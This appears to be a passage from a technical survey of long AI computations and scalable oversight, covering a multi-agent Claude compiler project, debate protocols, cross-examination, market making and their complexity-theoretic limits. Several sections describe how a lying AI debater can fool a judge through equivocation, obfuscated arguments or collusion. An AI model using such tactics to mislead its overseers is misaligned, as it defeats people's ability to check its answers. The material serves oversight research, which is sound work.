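The answer is one digit, so guessing would score about 10%. The network with the short view gets worse at the longest lengths because some sub-problems there are longer than any in its training data.

To find out why the network given the whole record failed, the researchers planted false clues in the training examples. In one set, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. That network scored 100% on new examples of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link, it copied the planted value 93% of the time and got 7% right, while the network with the short view got 87% right. Across six such tests, the network given the whole record scored at most 15% after the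 researchers broke the link, and the network with the short view scored at least 86%.

A reasoner that can't see the rest of the computation can't learn to rely on accidental patterns in it, which is a reason to use short contexts even when memory isn't limited. The paper also proves that a network given the whole record could imitate one that sees only part of it with little overhead, so training fails to select a rule that the network can represent.

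The evaluations are short, and even the longest group begins at about 3,000 tokens. The researchers also supplied every decomposition in the training examples. The MAKER run is much better evidence about long computations.

### Coding agents that keep their state in files

Software agents already do long jobs in many short sessions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one such job from early 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, which translates code in the C language into processor instructions. Over two weeks they ran nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites.

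Each agent ran in a loop. When a session ended, a new one started with an empty context and a fresh copy of the project, and had to work out from the files what to do next, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress notes. An agent claimed a task by writing a file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second one choose another. The agent then did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and deleted the file.

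No agent gave orders to the others or answered their questions, so the arrangement was 16 relays sharing one rewritable store, not a tree. As in Ought's trial, code and notes passed to newcomers who had seen nothing before, but this trial worked far better. Part of the reason must be that the agents read much faster than people, and another part is probably the tests. The players could learn from Project Euler only whether their final answer was right. The compiler's test suites checked thousands of small behaviours, so a newcomer could see at once what was broken. Carlini put most of his effort into these tests and the feedback around them. He wrote that the checker has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

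The tests also change what the project can show about long computations. A tree that simulates a machine can't leave a wrong step to fix later, but the tests let the agents make thousands of mistakes and repair them afterwards. Even so, progress had nearly stopped by the end because new features and repairs kept breaking code that had worked. One part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors had to fit in 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler never got it below 60. For that part, their compiler calls GCC, a widely used compiler written by people.

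The agents could easily work in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each could take a different one. Then they reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they did no better than one agent would have. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random few. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in those few files, so different agents could work on different bugs. This required a finished compiler that could already do the whole job. A tree that attempts a computation nobody has done before has no such reference.

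## Checking a long computation by debate

Suppose a tree reports the result of a million rounds of modular squaring, and nobody knows the factors of the modulus, which would allow a quick check. Rerunning the tree takes as much computation as the first run, and both runs may contain the same mistake. In a debate, a second system that disputes the answer has to show the judge where the error is, and the judge only has to check that step.

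Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models on such a game. Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing against copies of themselves. After training, a user can ask for an answer without running the debate.

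In an example from Irving and colleagues, two players debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switched to Hawaii she would lose, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska. The reasons for and against every destination would form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both players chose their best move at every turn. The scheme therefore depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test for each setting.

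"AI safety via debate" reports one small test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, could see the whole picture. Each named a digit, then they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels from the debate. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, accuracy fell to 74.4%, because the liar could switch digits during the game. The debaters were a search program that tried 10,000 continuations for each move with full access to the judge. The test therefore shows that the honest debater has the advantage when both play well, but not that training would produce debaters who play well.

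### From P to PSPACE

To find out how much a debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program H and let the debaters use unlimited computation. The class of problems a debate can settle grows with the number of statements the debaters make.

| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class | Sample problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question | P | Is the determinant of this matrix zero? |
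| One | Alice has a statement that H accepts | NP | Are 300 of these users all friends with one another? |
| Two | Alice has a statement that H accepts whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P | Does a formula of at most 50 symbols always agree with this longer one? |
| Any fixed number n | Alice can win an n-move game | ΣₙP | The same with more alternations |
| Polynomially many | Alice can win a long game | PSPACE | Can the first player force this formula to come out true? |

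In the two-statement example, Alice writes down a short formula. If it is not equivalent to the given formula, Bob names an input on which the two differ, and the judge evaluates both. Debates with a fixed number of statements define the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP, these levels all equal P, so it is only a conjecture that each added statement lets the judge decide more problems, just as the gaps between the classes described earlier are conjectures.

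The proof that debate reaches PSPACE takes only a few lines. By a standard theorem, any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of moves such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …),

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses the ∃ values and Bob chooses the ∀ values. If the formula is true, Alice always has a choice that keeps it true whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob always has a choice that keeps it false. At the end the judge evaluates H once.

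For example, take the claim that there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes

(x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

true. Alice sets x to true, waits for Bob's y, and sets z to the opposite. If she had set x to false, Bob would have set y to false and won on the first bracket. The game is an alternating polynomial-time machine in another form, so the 1981 theorem of Chandra and colleagues also shows that debate can't go beyond PSPACE.

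Irving and colleagues match debate to the definition of PSPACE by polynomially long games, and amplification to its definition by polynomially deep recursion. Debate can still be much shallower than amplification. To show that one holiday destination beats a thousand others, one debater names it and the other names the best rival, which takes two statements. An amplification tree that compares pairs of destinations needs about ten levels. It also needs a human to think of the right sub-questions, a task that debate gives to an opponent with an incentive to find them.

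### Halving a million steps

For a serial computation, the debaters can argue about the state halfway through. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the full procedure. Alice claims that a machine goes from one configuration to another in a certain number of steps. She states the configuration at the midpoint, and Bob says which half is wrong. They repeat this on the half he chose until one step is left, and the judge checks that step against the machine's rules.

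Suppose Alice claims that the adding machine, started on 1011, has stopped after eight steps with 1110 on its tape. The right answer is 1100.

| Round | Alice's claim | Bob's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 4 steps: seek, head on the blank after the last digit, tape 1011 | Steps 5 to 8 are wrong |
| 2 | After 6 steps: carry, head on the second digit, tape 1010 | Steps 5 and 6 are wrong |
| 3 | After 5 steps: carry, head on the last digit, tape 1011 | Step 6 is wrong |

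In step 6, the machine reads a 1 in control state carry, so it should write a 0 and move one cell left. Alice claimed that the head moved two cells, so she loses. Her claims in rounds 1 and 3 were true, but because her result was false, she had to lie somewhere.

If a claim about a stretch of steps is false, at least one of its halves is false whatever midpoint Alice gives, so Bob can always choose a false half. If Alice's claim is true and she always gives the true midpoint, both halves are true in every round, and Bob can only lead the judge to a correct step. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a run of 2²⁰ steps, about a million, is reduced to a single step after 20 rounds. The debate avoids the roughly 10²⁴⁷ calls that the tree that guessed midpoints needed for a run of this length, because Alice supplies the midpoint and Bob picks the half.

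For the last step of the debate, the judge needs to hold the machine's rules and two consecutive configurations. In the 2023 proof, the judge also checks that every midpoint is a well-formed configuration, so the total amount it reads grows as the state length times the logarithm of the number of steps. With a state of 1,000 tokens, a full debate about a million steps contains roughly 22,000 tokens of configurations, and the judge needs about 2,000 of them for the last step. Irving and colleagues point out that debate still reaches PSPACE when the judge sees only a sliding window of recent statements, as long as the statements are of polynomial length. In the halving game, Alice can repeat both ends of the disputed stretch in each round, and the judge can check that she copied them correctly.

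If the state is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can argue about fingerprints of it. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a protocol by Canetti and colleagues in which both parties run the machine and compare fingerprints of its state. A binary search finds a step where they agree on the state before it but not after it. The referee gets a short log of the cells that step read and wrote, with further fingerprints to prove that the cells belong to the agreed state. The length of the log grows with the logarithm of the state's size, so a memory of a billion cells needs about 30 fingerprints for each cell in the log. To cheat, a party would have to find two different texts with the same fingerprint. Computer scientists call such schemes refereed delegation, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that they are simpler and much more efficient than schemes with one untrusted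 prover.

The same halving works for trees whose branches run in parallel. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many there are up to 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, her total implies 76 primes in the upper half. There are 75, so Bob challenges that half. After ten rounds they disagree about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The tree for this count used 2,047 calls, and the debate follows one path from its root to a leaf.

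Checking only a single step also prevents most errors from accumulating. A judge who gets one step in a thousand wrong, at random, would decide a well-played debate correctly about 99.9% of the time, however long the run. Systematic errors are much more dangerous. If the judge always miscounts a certain long row of checkers, Alice can tell the truth up to that step, make the same mistake the judge would make, and continue correctly from there. The only wrong step Bob can then point to is the one the judge gets wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper lists judges who err on some questions as an open problem.

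Halving also fails when the steps involve chance. Suppose the computation simulates a million tosses of a fair coin, and Alice reports a million heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so halving finds no wrong step. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the run deterministic and restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game well, especially if small changes have large effects later. In the 2023 paper, Alice instead states the probability of each outcome, and both debaters contribute to the random draw that picks the outcome, so neither controls it. This works if the final result isn't too sensitive to small changes in those probabilities.

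### Why debate uses two provers

One untrusted prover is enough for ordinary programs. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, using conversation and random checks. This theorem is called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. It doesn't carry over to human judgement because of the method used to prove it.

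A small case shows the method. The judge wants to know how many of the four settings of x and y make "x or y" true, and the prover says three. The judge replaces "x or y" with

1 − (1 − x)(1 − y),

which gives the right result when x and y are 0 or 1 but also accepts other numbers. Adding this up over both values of y gives x + 1, which the prover sends. The judge checks that x + 1 totals 3 over x = 0 and x = 1. A prover who claimed four would have to send a different straight line, such as 2x + 1. Two different lines meet at most once, so if the judge works modulo 101 and picks x at random, the lie survives this round with a probability of at most 1 in 101. The judge then does the same for y, and finally has to evaluate the expression at the random values, perhaps x = 5 and y = 7. Shamir's proof adds steps that keep the polynomials simple, but it relies on the same kind of check.

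Suppose a person's verdict on a contract replaces "x or y". The contract includes one optional clause if x is 1 and another if y is 1. The person can judge all four possible contracts, but no contract corresponds to x = 5 and y = 7.

Complexity theorists model such a person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Theorists first used this idea to show the limits of proof methods. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so no method that relativises can settle P versus NP, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) explains. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Work from 1994 shows that it fails when the judge and the prover share a random oracle.

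The debate theorem relativises. In the formula ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, x₂, …), H can consult a human as often as its running time allows without changing the game. The judge only evaluates H at choices the debaters made, so every question to the human is a real one. In the halving debate, a million-step run may include thousands of human verdicts, but the judge has to obtain at most one, for the step in dispute. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgement as a black box in this way.

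Some computations need only one prover even when they use an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows this for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The prover supplies all the answers and proves that the output follows from them, and the judge checks a random sample against the oracle. If the output stays the same despite errors in 1% of the answers, a false output requires more than 1% of them to be wrong, and a sample of 300 includes at least one wrong answer with a probability of about 95%. The paper also covers oracles that are low-degree polynomials, which a judge can evaluate at points like x = 5.

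No such scheme covers every computation. If the result depends on every human verdict, a judge who checks only a sample of them will probably miss the one that is wrong. A serial chain in which each verdict determines the next question often depends on every verdict in this way. In a debate, Bob points to the wrong verdict.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the one-prover scheme for robust computations much more efficient by letting the judge restore the model to an earlier saved state and ask a different question. The restored model doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. In a test on circuits with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) questions to an image classifier, the judge asked a median of about 76. Checking was faster than direct evaluation for circuits with more than about seven million questions.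 The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind.

### How little the judge has to read

The halving judge reads whole configurations. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read, from the input and the debate together, to decide correctly when the honest side plays perfectly.

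For a Boolean circuit with s gates, it is at most

log₂(s) + 3.

Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her result or gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. In a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits for the gate's number and three more for Alice's values of that gate and its two inputs. A run of a million steps on a thousand-cell tape has a table of a billion entries. If a hundred gates compute each entry, the circuit has 10¹¹ gates and the judge reads 40 bits. Alice has to write out all 10¹¹ values and Bob has to check them, whereas in the halving debate she writes out only 20 midpoints. The judge must also work out which gates feed which, but this is easy here because every entry has the same wiring.

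The main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, for an input of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomially long advice text that depends only on the input's length. To show that debate covers the class, the 2026 paper applies the circuit trick to the judge. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and that judge's calculation fits in a circuit of polynomial size. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation gate by gate, Bob points to an error, and the real judge checks only that gate.

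In the other direction, a judge who reads only a·log₂(n) bits can reach fewer than n^a positions across all the paths its reading might take. The debaters can omit all other positions, which shortens the debate to polynomial length. A lookup table of polynomial size then describes everything the judge does, and this table is the advice.

The same count gives a lower limit. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so it has to read at least log₂(n) bits. Letting the judge toss coins and be wrong a third of the time saves at most three of these. Demirci and Say describe much older work by Condon and colleagues in which a judge with a few random bits settles any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. This doesn't contradict the limit, because that judge also reads the entire input, which the new measure counts.

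Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that is the minimum for a problem that depends on the whole input, and their upper bound grows with the size of the computation. For a circuit with 10¹⁸ gates, the cube of the input length, the upper bound is 63 bits, which is still very little. They also show that a higher minimum would be hard to prove. Proving that some problem in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would show that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and in February the best proven lower bound for an explicit problem was about 5n.

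The measure leaves out most of the resources a debate needs in practice. It puts no limit on the debaters' computation, and it doesn't count the length of what they write, although the proof shows that a judge who reads ℓ bits never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds. It also assumes that the debaters know exactly how the judge decides. When the judge is a large language model or a person, Alice can't write out the judge's calculation gate by gate. The 2026 paper's conclusion lists as an open problem how many human verdicts a debate would need when the computation involves human values.

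### Optimal play and what a person could check

The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect play, which no real system will achieve. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly optimal debaters will also be nearly honest, but they say this hope is far from a solid argument. Training might also cycle, with both debaters becoming honest and no longer practising how to expose lies, until one starts lying again and wins for a while.

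Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of which argues for the truth. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is trustworthy. But Irving's team wanted honesty to be the winning strategy and did not assume that the models were honest. Nothing forces the debaters to disagree, so both may defend the true answer. The objection is strongest when the models can gain from something outside the game, or when one is much better at arguing.

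The judge also has to accept the right step. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a certain lemma, and the debaters narrow this down to a claim that some object is unique. If both agree on the premises, a judge with basic mathematical training can see that the conclusion follows without knowing what the object is. Alice can't then move her objection to another line, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Every step of a Turing machine is this mechanical, but people's beliefs about a conclusion can affect how they judge an argument for it.

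A weaker claim covers problems whose answers can be supported by a written argument of polynomial length that a careful person could verify in full, given enough time. These are the problems in NP, with human judgement as part of the checking. For them, the 2023 paper proves that a debate can reduce the human's work to a constant number of judgements if the judge's answers are deterministic, and that the honest debater needs only polynomial time once it has the answer and its argument. A complete record of a million-step computation is such an argument, and the debate saves a person from reading every line.

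Beyond NP, the judge relies on an argument that nobody could read in full. According to *Debate update*, the original hope was that debate would still work there as long as a person could understand each local step. For example, a halving debate about the machine that counts for 10³⁰ steps on a 100-cell tape takes only 100 rounds, and the judge reads only a few short configurations. To begin, though, Alice has to state the configuration after 5 × 10²⁹ steps. A binary counter has a shortcut for computing it, but for a machine without one, neither Alice nor Bob could find the right midpoint.

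## Cross-examination and market making

In the halving debate, Alice has to write down the whole state at each midpoint, which she can't do if the machine has filled 10³⁰ cells of tape. Fingerprints would shorten her messages, but the theorems about debate allow the debaters unlimited computation, which is enough to find two tapes with the same fingerprint. If Alice only outlines the midpoint, she can wait to see which half Bob challenges and then fill in details that make that half true.

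Human debaters used the same trick, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Writeup* (2020). Two people argued about a physics puzzle before a judge who didn't understand it, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but early versions of the debate fell short. Dishonest debaters often avoided being refuted by using a phrase with two meanings. In a puzzle about a floating iceberg containing an air bubble, "the iceberg's displacement" could include the air or leave it out, and the debater chose whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

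Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, because three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first half, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each half is true if "between" includes the endpoints, but the total counts 5 twice.

### Questioning copies of the opponent

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is cross-examination. Before Bob chooses what to challenge, he can question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. The copy can't tailor its answer to what has happened since. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as erasing the opponent's memory and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true.

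In the example, Bob asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy says "above 5, up to and including 10", the claim about the second half is false, because only 7 qualifies. If the copy counts 5 in both halves, Bob challenges the step that adds the two halves. If different copies give different answers, he quotes the contradiction to the judge.

The same method works on long computations. Suppose a machine runs for 10³⁰ steps and rejects, but Alice claims that it accepts. The table of steps and cells may have 10⁶⁰ entries, and Alice never writes it out. The judge asks for single entries, each from a fresh copy of Alice that sees only the original problem and one question. A copy's answer can therefore depend only on which entry the question names, so Alice is committed to a complete table before the questioning starts.

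Her table begins with the right input and ends with the wrong verdict, so at least one entry doesn't follow from the entries above it. Suppose one such entry is at the left edge of the tape, just after step 4 × 10²⁹. Bob points to that entry, and the judge puts three questions to three copies.

| Copy | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | What is in cell 1 after step 4 × 10²⁹? | 1, no head |
| B | What is in cell 2 after step 4 × 10²⁹? | 0, no head |
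| C | What is in cell 1 after step 4 × 10²⁹ + 1? | 0, no head |

The head was on neither cell, so nothing could have changed cell 1, and Alice loses. Away from the edge, a check takes four questions, because an entry depends on three entries above it.

If a single Alice had heard all three questions, she would have answered 1 to the last one and moved her mistake to a part of the table that Bob hadn't asked about. She could keep moving it indefinitely as he asked more questions.

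Bob also has to know where the mistake is. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of one model, so each knows how the other would answer any question.

### Why cross-examination reaches NEXP

Because Alice supplies the table, the machine can guess. Her table needs one extra column to record the guess at each step. If some series of guesses leads the machine to accept, an honest Alice commits to the table for that series, and every check succeeds. If no such series exists, every possible table has a fault, and Bob names it. The step and cell numbers have only polynomially many digits, so the judge's work stays polynomial even though the table is exponentially large. Debate with cross-examination can therefore decide every problem in NEXP, while ordinary debate is limited to PSPACE.

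The colouring problem, the earlier example for NEXP, makes the argument even shorter. Alice claims that a valid three-colouring exists, and Bob names two linked points. The judge asks one copy of Alice for the first point's colour and another copy for the second's. If no valid colouring exists, any colours Alice commits to must give some linked pair the same colour.

Random answers don't protect Alice if she is lying. Suppose each point is given the colour her copies name most often for it. Some linked pair must then have the same colour. Each copy names that colour at least a third of the time, so the two answers match at least one time in nine. If the judge repeats the two questions 40 times with fresh copies, she escapes less than 1% of the time.

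Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the name "cross-examination" for the circuit trick described earlier. In that trick, Alice commits herself by writing down every gate's value, so the debate is as long as the computation. In Barnes and Christiano's version, she is committed because her copies are isolated, so she can defend a table she could never write out.

### Two provers who cannot communicate

The classical theorem behind this idea dates from 1991, when László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any NEXP problem by questioning two provers who can't talk to each other. This works even if both provers want to deceive the judge and agree on a story beforehand. Keeping them apart helps the judge much as questioning two suspects in separate rooms helps the police.

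These provers may be working together, so the judge can't rely on any of them to point out an error. If one entry in 10⁶⁰ is wrong, a million random checks have about a 1 in 10⁵⁴ chance of finding it. The proof therefore makes the provers encode the table with polynomials, so that a lie about one entry changes most of the values the judge might ask for.

Like Shamir's theorem about a single prover, this theorem doesn't relativise because it relies on polynomials. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the PCP theorem, which lets a judge check a specially encoded proof by reading three randomly chosen bits, also fails when computations use black boxes.

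Cross-examination needs no encoding, because Bob points to the fault. If a disputed entry records a person's verdict on a short question, the judge can ask copies of Alice for the question and then put it to a real person. However, cross-examination needs an opponent who wants to win and plays perfectly, whereas the 1991 theorem holds whatever the provers want.

### Market making

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, the predictor estimates the probability that the judge will eventually answer yes. The adversary then writes whatever argument would move the judge's opinion furthest from that prediction. The predictor sees the argument and predicts again, and this continues until its predictions stop changing. After training, users keep only the predictor.

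The name "market making" comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the judge ends up saying yes. A trader with an argument that would raise the judge's probability to 90% can buy shares for 60 cents that will be worth 90, a gain of 50%. A trader whose argument would lower it to 30% can buy "no" shares for 40 cents that will be worth 70, a gain of 75%. If the price has stopped moving, no remaining argument would change the judge's mind much. The price then shows what the judge would believe after hearing every argument, including those nobody had to make.

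Hubinger expects market making to come closer to the judge's considered opinion than a debate, in which the judge hears only the best case for each of two answers. He also requires both models to care only about the current step, because an adversary that planned ahead might release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each one. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the market idea to several language models that trade as they add evidence. The market's price settles on the models' shared belief, not on a prediction of a human judge's opinion, so Hubinger's proofs don't carry over directly.

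A critic objected that market making reaches only NP if the judge has to check every argument without trusting anyone. For example, a judge who can add only two numbers at a time would need about a thousand arguments to add up a thousand numbers, while a debate needs about ten rounds. Hubinger answered that the adversary can cite the predictor's own answers. For the list 3, 8, 5 and 1, the adversary argues that the predictor gives 11 for the first pair and 6 for the second, so the total is 17. If the predictor is right about shorter lists, the adversary can change the judge's mind about any wrong total for this list, so only the right total is stable.

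### Why stable predictions reach EXP and R

The EXP proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* applies the same induction to the table of steps and cells. It uses the questions from the weak HCH proof, and the judge considers only arguments of a few fixed forms.

Suppose the predictor is right about the adding machine after step 6 but wrongly predicts that it is in the state "done" after step 7. The adversary quotes the predictions for step 6 along with the machine's rule. The judge checks this one step and answers "carry, 0". The judge's answer now differs from the prediction, so the predictor has to change its prediction to stop losing. Since the judge can check step 0 directly, the only stable predictor is one that is right about every step.

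For the original question, the adversary names a step at which the machine stops and quotes the predictor's answer about that step. The judge doesn't have to calculate a limit on the running time, as the human in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* does, because the adversary has a reason to find the right step. The proof still needs step numbers that the judge can read, which keeps it within EXP.

Pointers remove that restriction, because each question can then contain the whole state, as in strong HCH. The judge accepts an argument that the next step stops the machine with a given verdict, or that it leads to a new state for which the predictor already gives that verdict. By induction on the number of steps left, a stable predictor is right about every machine that halts, so market making with pointers reaches R. The adversary gets no reward once the predictor is right, but wrong answers are ruled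 out because the adversary could argue against them.

### Which schemes survive a human judge

Irving compares proof systems by the class they reach and by whether the result relativises.

| Problems settled | Result doesn't relativise | Result relativises |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate | Two competing provers who can question copies of each other |
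| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers with pointers to a state of any size |

RE is the class of problems whose yes answers a machine can confirm in finite time. It includes the halting problem, so it is larger than R. A 2020 theorem by Ji and colleagues shows that entangled provers can prove the yes answers to every problem in RE, again by an encoding that fails with black boxes. In the version with competing debaters, Alice commits to an unlimited table, and the debaters share pointers into it that they can move one place at a time. The judge still does only polynomial work, however much the debaters do.

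The right-hand column is the relevant one for human judges. Every entry in it relies on competition between the two debaters, so it gives no protection if they cooperate to deceive the judge.

### How these schemes can fail

Copies of one model will often give the same answer without communicating. This is harmless in cross-examination, because a rule that all the copies follow commits them to a table. The risk is that a copy learns what the others have been asked. If the judge had asked the last copy in the example for cell 1 "one step later", the wording would have revealed that someone had asked about the step before. Shared notes would be even more harmful.

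Honest copies may also disagree with each other. One reader of the proposal pointed out that a debater could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies answer it differently, and then present the difference as a lie. The judge therefore has to decide which inconsistencies matter, which is easy when the answers are single symbols.

People are harder to question this way because nobody can copy them. Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed a definition, his absent teammate sees Alice's definition and one from her absent teammate, and tries to tell which is Alice's. Readers noticed that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should call for the test. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tried the team version, but they reported that cross-examination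 seemed to help in several practical examples. This is encouraging, though much weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

Training may never reach the perfect play that the proofs assume. Under cross-examination, a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, and consistent with its other copies. Barnes and colleagues think that the resulting game has no equilibrium. In most games, players can reach an equilibrium by choosing at random, but isolated copies can't coordinate their random choices.

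Market making can also reach an equilibrium in which wrong answers support each other. If the predictor gives 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2, an adversary that argues from those answers may find nothing to correct. The proofs avoid such circles because every argument refers to an earlier step or a state closer to the end. Questions about policy or ethics have no obvious order of this kind. In a debate, the opponent can at least point out a short circular argument.

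The market may also take a very long time to settle. Suppose the judge wants the number of heads among a thousand coins, can look at one coin at a time, and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. Each coin the adversary reveals moves the estimate by half a head, so the adversary can keep making profitable arguments until every coin is revealed. An adversary can also choose its evidence selectively, such as by presenting two of the largest numbers on a list as a random sample. Hubinger replied that a later argument could expose this, and he suggested attaching to each argument a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, which others could question. This helps only if the judge has time to hear the correction.

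The results for R and RE also rely on pointers to texts of any length, which no physical machine could store. Irving included that row mainly to complete the comparison and doesn't expect it to describe real systems. Even without pointers, the table for a run of 10³⁰ steps may have more entries than the Earth has atoms. Alice can defend it only if a copy of her can work out any entry on request, and Bob can attack it only if he can find the wrong entry.

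## What the honest debater must be able to compute

The optimal play that Irving and colleagues assume in their PSPACE theorem can take a lot of computation. In the formula game with 100 variables, a debater may have to search through up to 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰, to find a winning move, and every known method takes roughly exponential work on some formulas. Existing models can't do that much computation. The bound on how few bits a judge has to read also assumes optimal play, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computation as an open problem. In practice, debate depends on whether an honest debater with limited computation can beat a liar.

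### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update*, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano published in 2020, describes how the liar can win even when both debaters know that the claim is false. The liar splits the claim into many parts, knowing that at least one is false but not which one, and the honest debater can't find the false part either.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob can refute this without finding a factor, because 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any odd prime N, and 2^8050 leaves a remainder of 2,274 when divided by 8,051. Alice replies that a number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 89.7. She claims that there is no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Bob has to say which of these two claims is wrong. He can try all 88 candidates, and he finds 83.

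Now suppose the number has 2,048 bits and two prime factors of equal length. Bob's test still takes only a few thousand multiplications, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. But the list of possible factors now has more than 10³⁰⁰ entries, and once the ranges that are obviously too small have been ruled out, Bob can only guess which half contains a factor. The debate takes about a thousand halvings, and his chance of guessing right every time is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. If he could reliably choose the right half, he could factor the number.

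A judge might still see through this example, because the proof that Bob's test works is short and Alice's list is absurdly long. A trick from logic gives Alice an argument that is harder to dismiss. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true as far as either debater knows. She argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these is false. She then defends each of them with a further uncertain statement, B or C, which gives four steps:

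| Step in Alice's argument | False only when |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A is false and B is false |
| C implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four steps is false, and each is equally likely to be false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million steps, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 1,000 of them at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the false one.

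The judge can't throw out long arguments in which nobody can find a mistake. When Alice is honest and her argument is long, a dishonest Bob can say what the honest Bob said before, that there is a mistake somewhere but he can't find it. In both debates, nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano's team found that they could build such arguments for every physics question from their debates. The honest arguments were also long, and two of the honest argument trees had around 30 parts each with less than half of the tree written out. At the bottom of a tree, the debaters' estimates were sometimes as close as 96% and nearly 100%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

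The team concluded that if the honest debater has limited computation, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify within that limit. For polynomial-time debaters, these conclusions correspond to the class MA, which is NP with a judge who may toss coins, rather than PSPACE. Amplification has the same problem. A tree can split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and nobody can tell it from a sound tree without expanding all of it.

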